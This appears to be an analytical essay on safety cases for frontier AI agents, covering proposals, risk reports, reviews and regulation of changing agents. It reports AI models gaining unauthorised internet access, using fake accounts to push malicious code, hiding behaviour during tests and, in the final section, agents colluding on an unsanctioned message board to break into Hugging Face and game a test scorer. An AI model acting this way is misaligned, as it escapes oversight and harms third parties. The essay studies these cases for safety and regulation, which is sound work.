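All of these failures have close parallels under safety cases. Engineers in Wales relied on signallers to catch a software fault that also affected the signallers' screen. Railtrack assessed the safety of companies that paid it for access to the track. Warnings about Ajax did not reach ministers. Changing the form of the paperwork would not have tested the assumptions, made the reviewers independent or got the information to the people deciding.

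A safety case might have helped by making Boeing state in one place that safety depended on a single sensor and on pilots responding quickly. But Boeing's hazard analysis already contained the assumption about pilots, and the reviewers accepted it. The crashes also suggest, in answer to Ladkin's question, that engineers working to prescriptive rules can be too ready to believe that a design is safe.

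### Experiments that could settle more of the argument

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare safety cases directly with prescriptive certification. Engineers would justify aircraft software with either a structured safety argument, a detailed log of hazards, or the records required by DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard. Researchers would first use interviews and observation to assess how well the engineers understood how their software could contribute to an accident. They would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

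Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to the software for an ordinary aircraft's wheel brakes, which engineers understand well, but might prevent more incidents in software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. Nobody has carried out the study. It would be expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for the same safety work twice, so the researchers think detailed case studies are more realistic.

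In a cheaper experiment, researchers could plant known faults in the documents for an imaginary system, then ask half the reviewers to check the argument that the system is safe and the other half to look for ways it could cause harm. This would test Leveson's claim directly, but Habli and colleagues mention no such experiment.

It need not be very large. Suppose the first group would find 50% of the faults and the second 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

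n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

attempts to find a fault. With five faults in each set of documents, that is 18 reviewers per group, or somewhat more because one person's five results are not independent. A regulator could recruit that many from its own staff and industry. The planted faults would have to include missing hazards as well as mistakes on the page, since a hazard that nobody has listed is the hardest kind to notice.

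## What would a safety case for a frontier AI agent have to show?

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in 2024, although the evidence that safety cases prevent accidents was still weak. They did so because future models might help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and nobody knew enough to write detailed rules for such models. A safety case would at least let a developer explain why it thought a model was safe enough, and let other people look for mistakes.

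### The proposals of 2024

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step procedure. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the software around them and the people who check their output. It lists the outcomes it has to prevent, such as a model's files leaving the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that business customers will obey the terms of service. It divides the whole into smaller systems, then argues that none of them could cause a catastrophe alone. Finally, it argues that they could not cause one together, which matters because a developer may run millions of copies of a model at once.

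Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for the last two steps. The inability argument is that the model could not do the harm even if nobody restricted it. The control argument is that restrictions and monitoring outside the model would prevent the harm even if the model or a user tried to cause it. The trustworthiness argument is that the model could do the harm but reliably won't. If AI systems become too complex for people to judge, developers might use a deference argument, which relies on the advice of other AI systems that have proved credible.

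They expected developers to move through the four in that order as models improved. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models, and none got the top rating on all three.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) considered how a regulator could use safety cases. It could require developers to submit them only to help officials learn about the technology, or it could make its approval a condition of release. Fixed rules have the advantage of being public, cheaper to follow and easier to enforce consistently. But they are poorly suited to a fast-changing technology, and the few companies that develop frontier AI have the resources for the extra work that safety cases require. Buhl and colleagues concluded that safety cases were worth using for the highest-risk systems, provided that regulators hired people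 able to review them.

They illustrated the idea with a sketch in which unacceptable risk means at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, showing from experience that the risk is below this threshold would take 30 million years without such an event. Almost all the support would therefore have to come from reasoning about what the model can do and how it behaves.

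### From a claim to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out an inability argument about cyberattacks in detail. They made the top claim qualitative because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect a test score to a numerical level of risk. The template came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government institute that tests advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

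| Claim | Support | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Analysis of familiar attacks, and monitoring for new kinds | A new kind of attack does its harm before anyone can respond |
| It cannot make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | Expert study of attackers, methods and targets | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
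| It would need to score above a set threshold on certain puzzles to give that much help | Trials of people with different levels of skill | The developer chose puzzles that the model is bad at |
| It scored below the threshold | Test results and an independent review | The testers made an error |
| The tests brought out its full ability | Records of the tools, instructions and extra training that testers tried | Attackers have better tools or data, or the model underperformed deliberately |

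The puzzles are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses in software and another tests exploiting them. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 5 of 50 puzzles and apprentices solve 20. If non-experts working with the model solve 9, the model has helped them, but not enough to make them as good as apprentices. Testers would also run the model as an agent, because an attacker could do the same and might get better results that way than by asking it questions.

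Goemans and colleagues consider the easiest attacks first, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. This inference is sensible for human attackers, whose skills tend to build on each other, but it is less reliable for AI models, which can do some things that experts find difficult and fail at others that beginners find easy.

The whole argument also holds only until models become too capable. If the next model helps non-experts solve 24 puzzles, the claim is false and a better test cannot repair the argument. The developer then has to use a different kind of argument, for which the evidence is usually weaker. When Goemans and colleagues wrote, they thought then-current models were very unlikely to underperform on purpose, and harm from a model acting by itself was still speculative.

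Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. The incidents still count against an inability argument, because such an argument has to hold without safeguards.

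### Why evidence about an agent is harder to get

The speed-limit terminal on the Cambrian lines did one task, and engineers could have listed the ways it might fail. A general agent may do tasks as different as booking travel and rewriting a company's accounting software. Goemans and colleagues consider uncertainty about whether the case is complete to be perhaps the central difficulty for these safety cases, because models are opaque and can do so many different things. Reviewers have no agreed list of hazards to compare with the developer's.

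The number of tasks is a problem too. Suppose a developer tests an agent on 100,000 varied tasks and sees no serious failure. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 serious failures in 100,000 tasks. If customers then give the agent ten million tasks a day, it could still fail seriously up to 300 times a day. This bound assumes that the customers' tasks resemble the tests, but Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively spend far more effort than the testers on finding ways round a model's safeguards.

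Unlike a train's brakes, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. I. J. Good's measure of evidence, which compares how likely a result is under two explanations, shows how much this weakens a test. If a trustworthy model would pass 99% of the time, and an untrustworthy one that usually recognises tests would pass 95% of the time, a pass is only 1.04 times as likely from the trustworthy model. It therefore gives a reviewer almost no reason to think the model is trustworthy rather than untrustworthy.

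XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. The improvement would support a claim about behaviour in service only if it came from training.

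Records of past behaviour can help only if someone searches them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. Staff didn't notice that this search had missed a set of transcripts until they were gathering files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

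That is reassuring, but four successes are a small test of a search method. With so few trials the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate, so the full formula is needed:

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.53

A search that misses up to about half of all incidents could still have found all four. The four were also similar, since they all occurred in tests built by the same company. Anthropic could learn more by planting a few hundred varied examples in the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

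Knowing an agent's design can't yet make up for limited testing, because nobody can calculate the agent's behavior from a description of its training. Clymer and colleagues thought that showing a model was not merely pretending to share its developer's aims would probably require fundamental research advances.

### The critique from York

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York accept that safety cases could be useful for frontier AI, but think that AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. The 2024 papers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and other industries. That comparison doesn't support the AI version if it leaves out what those industries do.

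Their main objection is that AI researchers concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the tests before it enters service are only part of the evidence. AI developers also have to make some choices early. For instance, a developer may be able to improve a model's performance by letting it reason in a form that people can't read. If the developer writes a safety case only for release, it has already lost a way of monitoring the model by then. If it had started the safety case before training, it would have had to justify that choice.

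The York researchers also find the hazard analysis weak. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe in terms such as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. The York researchers ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. If an agent deletes records to finish a task sooner, the same fault is a nuisance in a shop's stock system but a danger in a hospital. Safety engineers would first identify the fault, then estimate how severe the harm could be in each setting.

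The cyber template also has a gap. It supports the claim that new kinds of attack pose no risk directly with a monitoring plan, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency plan, without arguing that these would be enough. It lists reasons for doubt, including a developer's reluctance to withdraw a profitable model, but leaves the answers for a fuller safety case.

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative for two hazards, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and one that hides its real aims. For each, the developer gives evidence from development, deployment and use. For weapons, the developer might first check the training data for dangerous material. It can't remove all of it, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds another training method for the requests that still get through, and records the remaining risk. A named risk owner then decides whether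 to accept that risk.

They suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a guide to that decision, even for a tiny chance of human extinction, where the possible harm seems unlimited. This doesn't quite work, because ALARP requires reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and no cost is grossly disproportionate to an unlimited benefit. An absolute limit on risk, which British regulators also use, would be more useful here.

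Part of the disagreement is about emphasis. Goemans and colleagues said that decisions before deployment also mattered, and Buhl and colleagues noted that some industries start a safety case before the system exists. The harder problem for the York approach is that a record of careful choices is convincing only if engineers know what the choices achieve. Aircraft designers know how to make a fan blade survive a bird strike, but AI developers know much less about which training decisions would prevent deception, so their evidence from development will be weaker than an engine maker's. AI developers should still collect this evidence, since a reviewer can't reconstruct those decisions afterwards.

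### Does the format harm the reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the safety case format itself in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He worries that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will make them worse at noticing that it isn't. Nancy Leveson made the same complaint about safety cases in engineering. Greenblatt adds that an AI company probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, so its staff would be under pressure to produce a bad one.

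He would have companies publish risk reports instead. These would gather the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' private views, but need not reach a verdict. Outside experts would check each report and anything the company had removed from the public version.

Greenblatt also gives the best argument against his own proposal. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if the developer has to demonstrate safety, but a reason to carry on if critics have to demonstrate danger. He agrees that the burden should be on the developer, but doubts that "your safety case is poor" would persuade anyone to halt a valuable project. He would let companies include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

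Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout a system's life, and that Greenblatt is describing paper safety instead. This is a fair description of good practice, but Nimrod's engineers had the same guidance available. One reader, commenting on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, noted that safety cases will probably be tied to the release of new models, while a company can publish a risk report at any time. Risk reports would therefore suit models that a company uses internally for months before release.

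Greenblatt's objection assumes that nobody will stop the company, but under a licensing law a regulator can refuse a licence if the safety case is poor. The need for a licence also gives the developer an even stronger motive to make its model look safe. A regulator could ask for both a safety case and a risk report, and require the people who write the risk report to work separately from those who need the licence.

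### The BIG argument

Another group at York starts from the setting where someone will use the AI. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call their approach balanced because it weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, integrated because it connects social questions with technical ones, and grounded because it uses established safety engineering.

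The approach has a top-level ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. This ethical argument depends on an argument about the whole system, including the people who work with it and what happens outside its operating conditions. The system argument depends on arguments about the AI models inside, with one pattern for models trained for a single purpose and another for general-purpose models.

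The advantage is that a reviewer can trace a hazard down to the model's training. For example, one software system recommends doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden dose changes can injure these patients. Doctors made a large change in 3% of the cases studied, but the software would have done so in 35%. The researchers reduced this to 8% by giving the model information about the previous dose and penalizing large dose changes during training. That is still more than twice the doctors' rate, so the system argument would have to justify it or include another safeguard, such as a limit on how far the dose can change at once.

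For general-purpose models, the researchers mostly redraw the categories of Clymer and colleagues as a diagram, and require the developer to define terms such as "unacceptable outcome". They say this kind of argument is at an early stage and has had no independent scrutiny. They also accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying wherever a model is used.

The BIG argument would therefore help most with an agent that has a specific job. A hospital that uses one to arrange appointments could list the hazards, limit the agent's access to records and give staff a way to correct it, while the developer supplied the argument about the model. England divides responsibility for health software in a similar way. If the developer sells the same agent to anyone for any purpose, nobody can write the system argument, and the safety case has to rely mostly on the argument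 about the model, which the researchers consider the least mature part.

### What developers now publish

Developers have adopted some of these ideas voluntarily. The version of Google DeepMind's safety framework that the BIG researchers examined uses safety cases to show that the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of misuse once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Safety cases used to be central to Anthropic's policy too, but its approach has moved closer to Greenblatt's.

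Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, has a chapter on risk reports, with procedures for choosing outside reviewers, giving them access and publishing what they find. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had already written a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which they judged that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not fully negligible.

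Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must produce something closer to a safety case. When they release a model that could pose risks to society as a whole, they must give the EU's AI Office a model report that justifies in detail why those risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold, which are in effect its defeaters. For each relevant test, developers must provide at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials don't have to rely on selected examples. Developers don't need the AI Office to approve the report before release, as they would under a licensing system.

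### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example of what a developer can now argue. Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It claims, for example, that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour. It also claims to have considered enough kinds of threat, which is as important as the shuttle operator's equivalent claim that its list of hazards is complete.

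Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment by citing its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It thinks each of these alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they justify "very unlikely".

Combining several modest arguments is reasonable if they can fail separately. But Anthropic knows its earlier models were sound partly from their results on similar tests. A model that could recognise those tests and behave deceptively during them would undermine both lines of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, which also weakens any comparison with earlier models.

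*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that in the report Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. These disclosures are some evidence that companies can be candid in risk reports. The gap also means that a safeguard had been weaker than Anthropic believed when it assessed the risk earlier.

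METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

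So the reviewers reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, but with a more fragile argument. Theirs is essentially an inability argument, which weakens as models become more capable. A regulator who saw only that both parties rated the risk "low" would miss this difference. The regulator would need to know which claim each party relied on and what would happen to the conclusion if that claim failed.

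The same weakness is already visible in the assessment of whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on this subject did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic's best tests based on set tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

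Reviewers' access has changed quickly. For the October review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. That month, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026) in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it had no power to veto their analysis. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from agents that the companies use internally.

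Giving a reviewer better access doesn't necessarily let the public check the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid giving competitors useful information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to trust METR.

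## What happens to an approval when an AI agent changes after deployment?

A British nuclear licence names a site and the installations on it, which change slowly. A licence for an AI agent would have to name a version of the agent, which the developer may replace within months. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists the release dates of 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested, all released between April 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six months after Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 three months after that. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 three months later. Reviewing safety cases every five years, as the offshore regime does, would be far too slow for such models.

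An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Suppose a regulator has approved an agent that pays invoices for small businesses. It reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to an order and makes the payment. Its safety case claims that it very rarely pays the wrong person, that it can access only the email and accounts of the business it works for, and that it isn't capable of breaking into other companies' computers.

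### Six kinds of change

| What changes | What it can invalidate | Would the developer notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training | Almost any claim that rests on tests of the old model | Yes, unless another company supplies the model |
| Scaffolding or tools | Claims about what the agent can do and what it can reach | Yes, unless a customer adds the tool |
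| Memory built up in use | The claim that the agent in service behaves like the one in the tests | Probably not, because each customer's copy changes differently |
| Users and tasks | The operating conditions, and any failure rate from the old tasks | Only by studying how customers use the agent |
| Other agents it deals with | Claims that rest on testing one agent at a time | Often not, because other companies may run those agents |
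| Knowledge of an ability it already had | Any claim that the agent is unable to do harm | Only once someone finds the ability, and that could be an attacker |

A developer can release new weights under an existing model name. The AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A licence for "Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a supplier can also update a model without involving the company that built its agent on it, so that company can't freeze the configuration that the regulator approved.

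An agent's memory can cause trouble even if its weights and software stay exactly as approved. A customer in a hurry might tell the invoice agent to pay one supplier without an order. If the agent stores this as a general rule, it could pay a forged invoice from the same supplier six months later.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hypothetical example of how an update to one AI system can affect another. One system in a hospital scores each patient's risk from surgery. Its maker updates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A different company's system uses those scores to set how sensitive the alarms are after the operation. That company tested its system on the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well even though nobody has changed them.

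### How much scaffolding and computing matter

Researchers have measured the effect of scaffolding mostly on programming tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffolding, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in the SWE-bench Pro test with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Some larger differences are less reliable. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which five scaffolds for one model produced scores up to 27.4 points apart. But one of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the gap came from how well the researchers had connected it. Many comparisons also run each pair of model and scaffold only once, so chance can affect the scores. *What Does a Harness Buy?* checked scaffolds against repeated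 runs and still found real effects for particular pairs, although a scaffold that helped one model could hurt another.

Changing the scaffold has little effect on some models' scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. For two of the models, only one pair of scaffolds gave significantly different scores, and the gap was 1.7 points. The scaffold had more effect on the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used. One of these models needed 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 1.3 million with another.

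Steady scores can still be misleading. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. If the old version of an invoice agent failed ten harmless tasks and the new version fails ten that involve forged invoices, their scores are the same, but only the old version is safe to use.

More computing can also make an agent more capable. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured how much models improved on a set of hacking challenges when each attempt could cost more than 80 cents. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6, because most of the challenges it could solve cost it less than 80 cents. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and found large gains in several fields, including cybersecurity. Newer models reached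 higher scores with these larger token limits, so tests with a fixed low limit may increasingly understate what the latest models can do.

A claim that an agent cannot do something has to specify a budget, because a customer who spends more could make the claim false without changing the agent.

### What an update does to the test evidence

Suppose the developer tests the invoice agent on 30,000 independent tasks, typical of its work in service, and sees no serious failure. The 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, the test results are still compatible with up to about 100 serious failures a day.

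The developer then releases an update. As with the hospital shuttle, a strict reviewer would restart the count. If the new version passes 3,000 tests, the bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000, or up to 1,000 failures a day. The new version may well be safer than the old one, but the evidence for its safety is ten times weaker.

The simplest solution is to run another 30,000 tests, which is much cheaper for an agent than for a driverless car. The tasks should be new, so that engineers cannot tune the agent to them. But for some updates the developer can keep most of the old evidence by showing that the change affects only certain tasks.

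Suppose the update adds a tool for paying in foreign currencies, which the agent uses in 1% of tasks. If the agent handles all other tasks as before, its failure rate is at most

old bound + share of tasks affected × failure rate in those tasks

Before it is tested on foreign payments, the agent could fail at all of them, so the bound is 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101, or 10,100 failures a day. If it passes 3,000 such tests, the bound falls to 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00011, or 110 a day. So 3,000 well-chosen tests restore nearly all the old assurance. However, the calculation combines two 95% bounds, so we can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

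The developer also has to check that the agent handles other payments as it did before. The new tool's description is probably in the agent's instructions for every task, so it could affect the agent's behaviour even when the agent doesn't use the tool. The developer could run both versions on the same domestic payments and compare what they do. Agents rarely do the same thing twice, so the developer should also compare repeated runs of the old version to see how much variation is normal.

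This argument doesn't work for new weights. Retraining could affect every task, so the share of tasks that could be affected is 100%, and the old tests contribute nothing to the bound. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends that reviewers fully understand a change, and know its limits, before they accept it. Nobody can yet do this for a retrained frontier model. The old results can still show the developer where to look for problems.

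### Dynamic safety cases

After release, the developer can collect evidence much faster than it could in testing. A dynamic safety case uses that evidence to keep the argument up to date. Each important claim has a live measurement and a threshold, like the safety performance indicators for driverless cars. When a measurement crosses its threshold, software flags the claim, and people decide whether to restrict the agent, change the argument or dismiss the flag as a false alarm. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits Denney and colleagues with the original idea of dynamic safety cases, and Cârlan and colleagues proposed them for frontier AI in 2024.

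The developer could monitor the claim that the invoice agent rarely pays the wrong person by tracking the share of payments that customers reverse. It could monitor the claim about what the agent can reach by counting blocked attempts to connect to other systems. Ordinary use doesn't reliably show whether the agent is capable of hacking, so the developer has to keep testing for that.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a similar routine. Testers keep attacking the safeguards after release, using new methods found on social media and black markets. The developer updates its estimate of the risk and has to respond before the estimate passes a set limit, leaving enough margin to finish the repair. If the risk is rising by 10% a week and a repair takes four weeks, the developer has to start by the time the risk reaches 68% of the limit (1/1.1⁴).

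Researchers disagree about how much new data should affect a claim. One approach treats the claim as refuted once the data cross a threshold. More recent work by Denney and colleagues uses counts from operation to gradually adjust the probabilities in the argument. A gradual method is less likely to overreact to chance, but it can hide the effect of an update to the agent. Suppose the invoice agent passed 30,000 tests, and its updated version then has two serious failures in its first 20,000 tasks. The combined failure rate is 1 in 25,000, but the new version's rate is 1 in 10,000. The calculation has to give less weight to evidence from the old version, or leave it out.

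Live data also include only the failures that someone notices. If monitoring detects a fraction q of serious failures and reports none in n tasks, the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/(n × q)

A million tasks without a reported failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million if monitoring caught every failure. If monitoring caught only 1% of failures, the bound would be 3 in 10,000, which is weaker than the bound from the original 30,000 tests. The developer can estimate the share of failures that monitoring catches by planting known failures.

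A sensitive monitor produces false alarms, which people then have to review. Suppose an agent completes about a million harmless tasks a day and makes 100 serious errors. A monitor that catches 90 of those errors and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless tasks would give reviewers about 1,090 flags a day, 92% of them false. People who spend their days dismissing false alarms are likely to dismiss some real ones too.

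### Four rules for change

The strictest rule is to require a new approval for every significant change. This suits a nuclear reactor, but if each review of an AI model took three months, the regulator might approve a version just as its successor came out. Customers would be left with the older model and any faults the developer had already fixed in the new one. Someone also has to decide which changes are significant. British train companies decide this themselves, and an AI developer would have the same incentive to call a change minor. The rule also wouldn't cover changes that nobody submits for approval, such as when an agent's memory grows or its customers find a new use for it.

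Under an extension, the regulator adds the new version to the existing approval after examining only the parts that changed. CERRE notes that the EU's general guidance on product rules already lets manufacturers skip retesting anything a modification doesn't affect. The foreign-payments tool is a good candidate for an extension, but new weights are a poor one because nobody can show which behaviour is unaffected. Risk can also accumulate over several small extensions. Ten tools like the foreign-payments one, each with 3,000 clean tests, would double the bound to 2 in 10,000, and confidence in the total would fall with each addition. A regulator should therefore compare each new version with the one it first approved as well as the previous one.

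A regulator can also approve changes in advance. A plan like the FDA's for medical software would work for routine updates to the invoice agent, such as new instructions for reading receipts. Buhl and colleagues sketch a version for frontier AI in which the safety case includes a buffer for the improvement the developer expects from a year of better scaffolding and prompting, and from some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

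The buffer is a good idea because it covers improvements that customers make as well as the developer's own, but the right size is hard to know. On the hacking challenges, a ten-point buffer would have been ample for GPT-5.5 when its budget rose but far too small for Claude Opus 4.8. The developer also has to keep testing a model after release to know when the buffer has run out.

Continuous monitoring, with a power to suspend, is the only one of these rules that covers changes nobody chose to make. However, the regulator can usually act only after something has gone wrong. That may be acceptable for a mistaken payment, which a bank can sometimes reverse, but not for help with a biological weapon. A regulator will also hesitate to suspend an agent that 50,000 businesses rely on to pay their suppliers. Going back to the previous version would cause less disruption, but wouldn't help if that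 version had the same dangerous ability.

The best scheme for an agent would probably combine these rules. The regulator could require a new approval when new weights make the agent much more capable, extend the existing approval to cover separate tools, and approve routine updates in advance. Monitoring would have to cover all other changes, including those that developers are least likely to notice.

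### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires new approval for some changes and allows others to be approved in advance. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment. Before selling one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to CERRE, this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

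Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that can require a new assessment. It exempts changes that result from a system's continued learning in use, as long as the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable in July. A summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

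CERRE applies the rule to software that ranks job applicants for a shop. If the shop starts using it to choose employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, that is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one, because it depends on whether the original assessment anticipated the replacement. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A regulator could limit this by accepting a planned change only if the plan includes a test and a pass mark.

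The rule works poorly for general-purpose agents. CERRE points out that such a system usually has no original assessment that defines its purpose, so there is nothing to compare a change with. If the developer adds tools and planning, the agent might begin ranking job applicants as part of a larger task, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. The invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so its developer could replace the model without triggering the rule.

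### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them a research prototype that it did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

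An approval to release a model would not have covered this, because OpenAI was using the models internally. It had also turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. CERRE notes that the EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

A safety case for the tests themselves would have been more useful. OpenAI would have had to argue that the agents could not reach the internet or each other, and that staff would stop the tests if they did. The agents escaped through software flaws that nobody had known about, so a safety case could not have listed them. But the supposedly isolated agents all used the same internal store of software packages, and a reviewer could have asked whether they might communicate through it. Tests of single agents would also have underestimated what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues thought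 the agents together had reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work.

Monitoring had picked up warnings well before the attack. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes what happened to them:

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no shutdown |
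| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of the package store | OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
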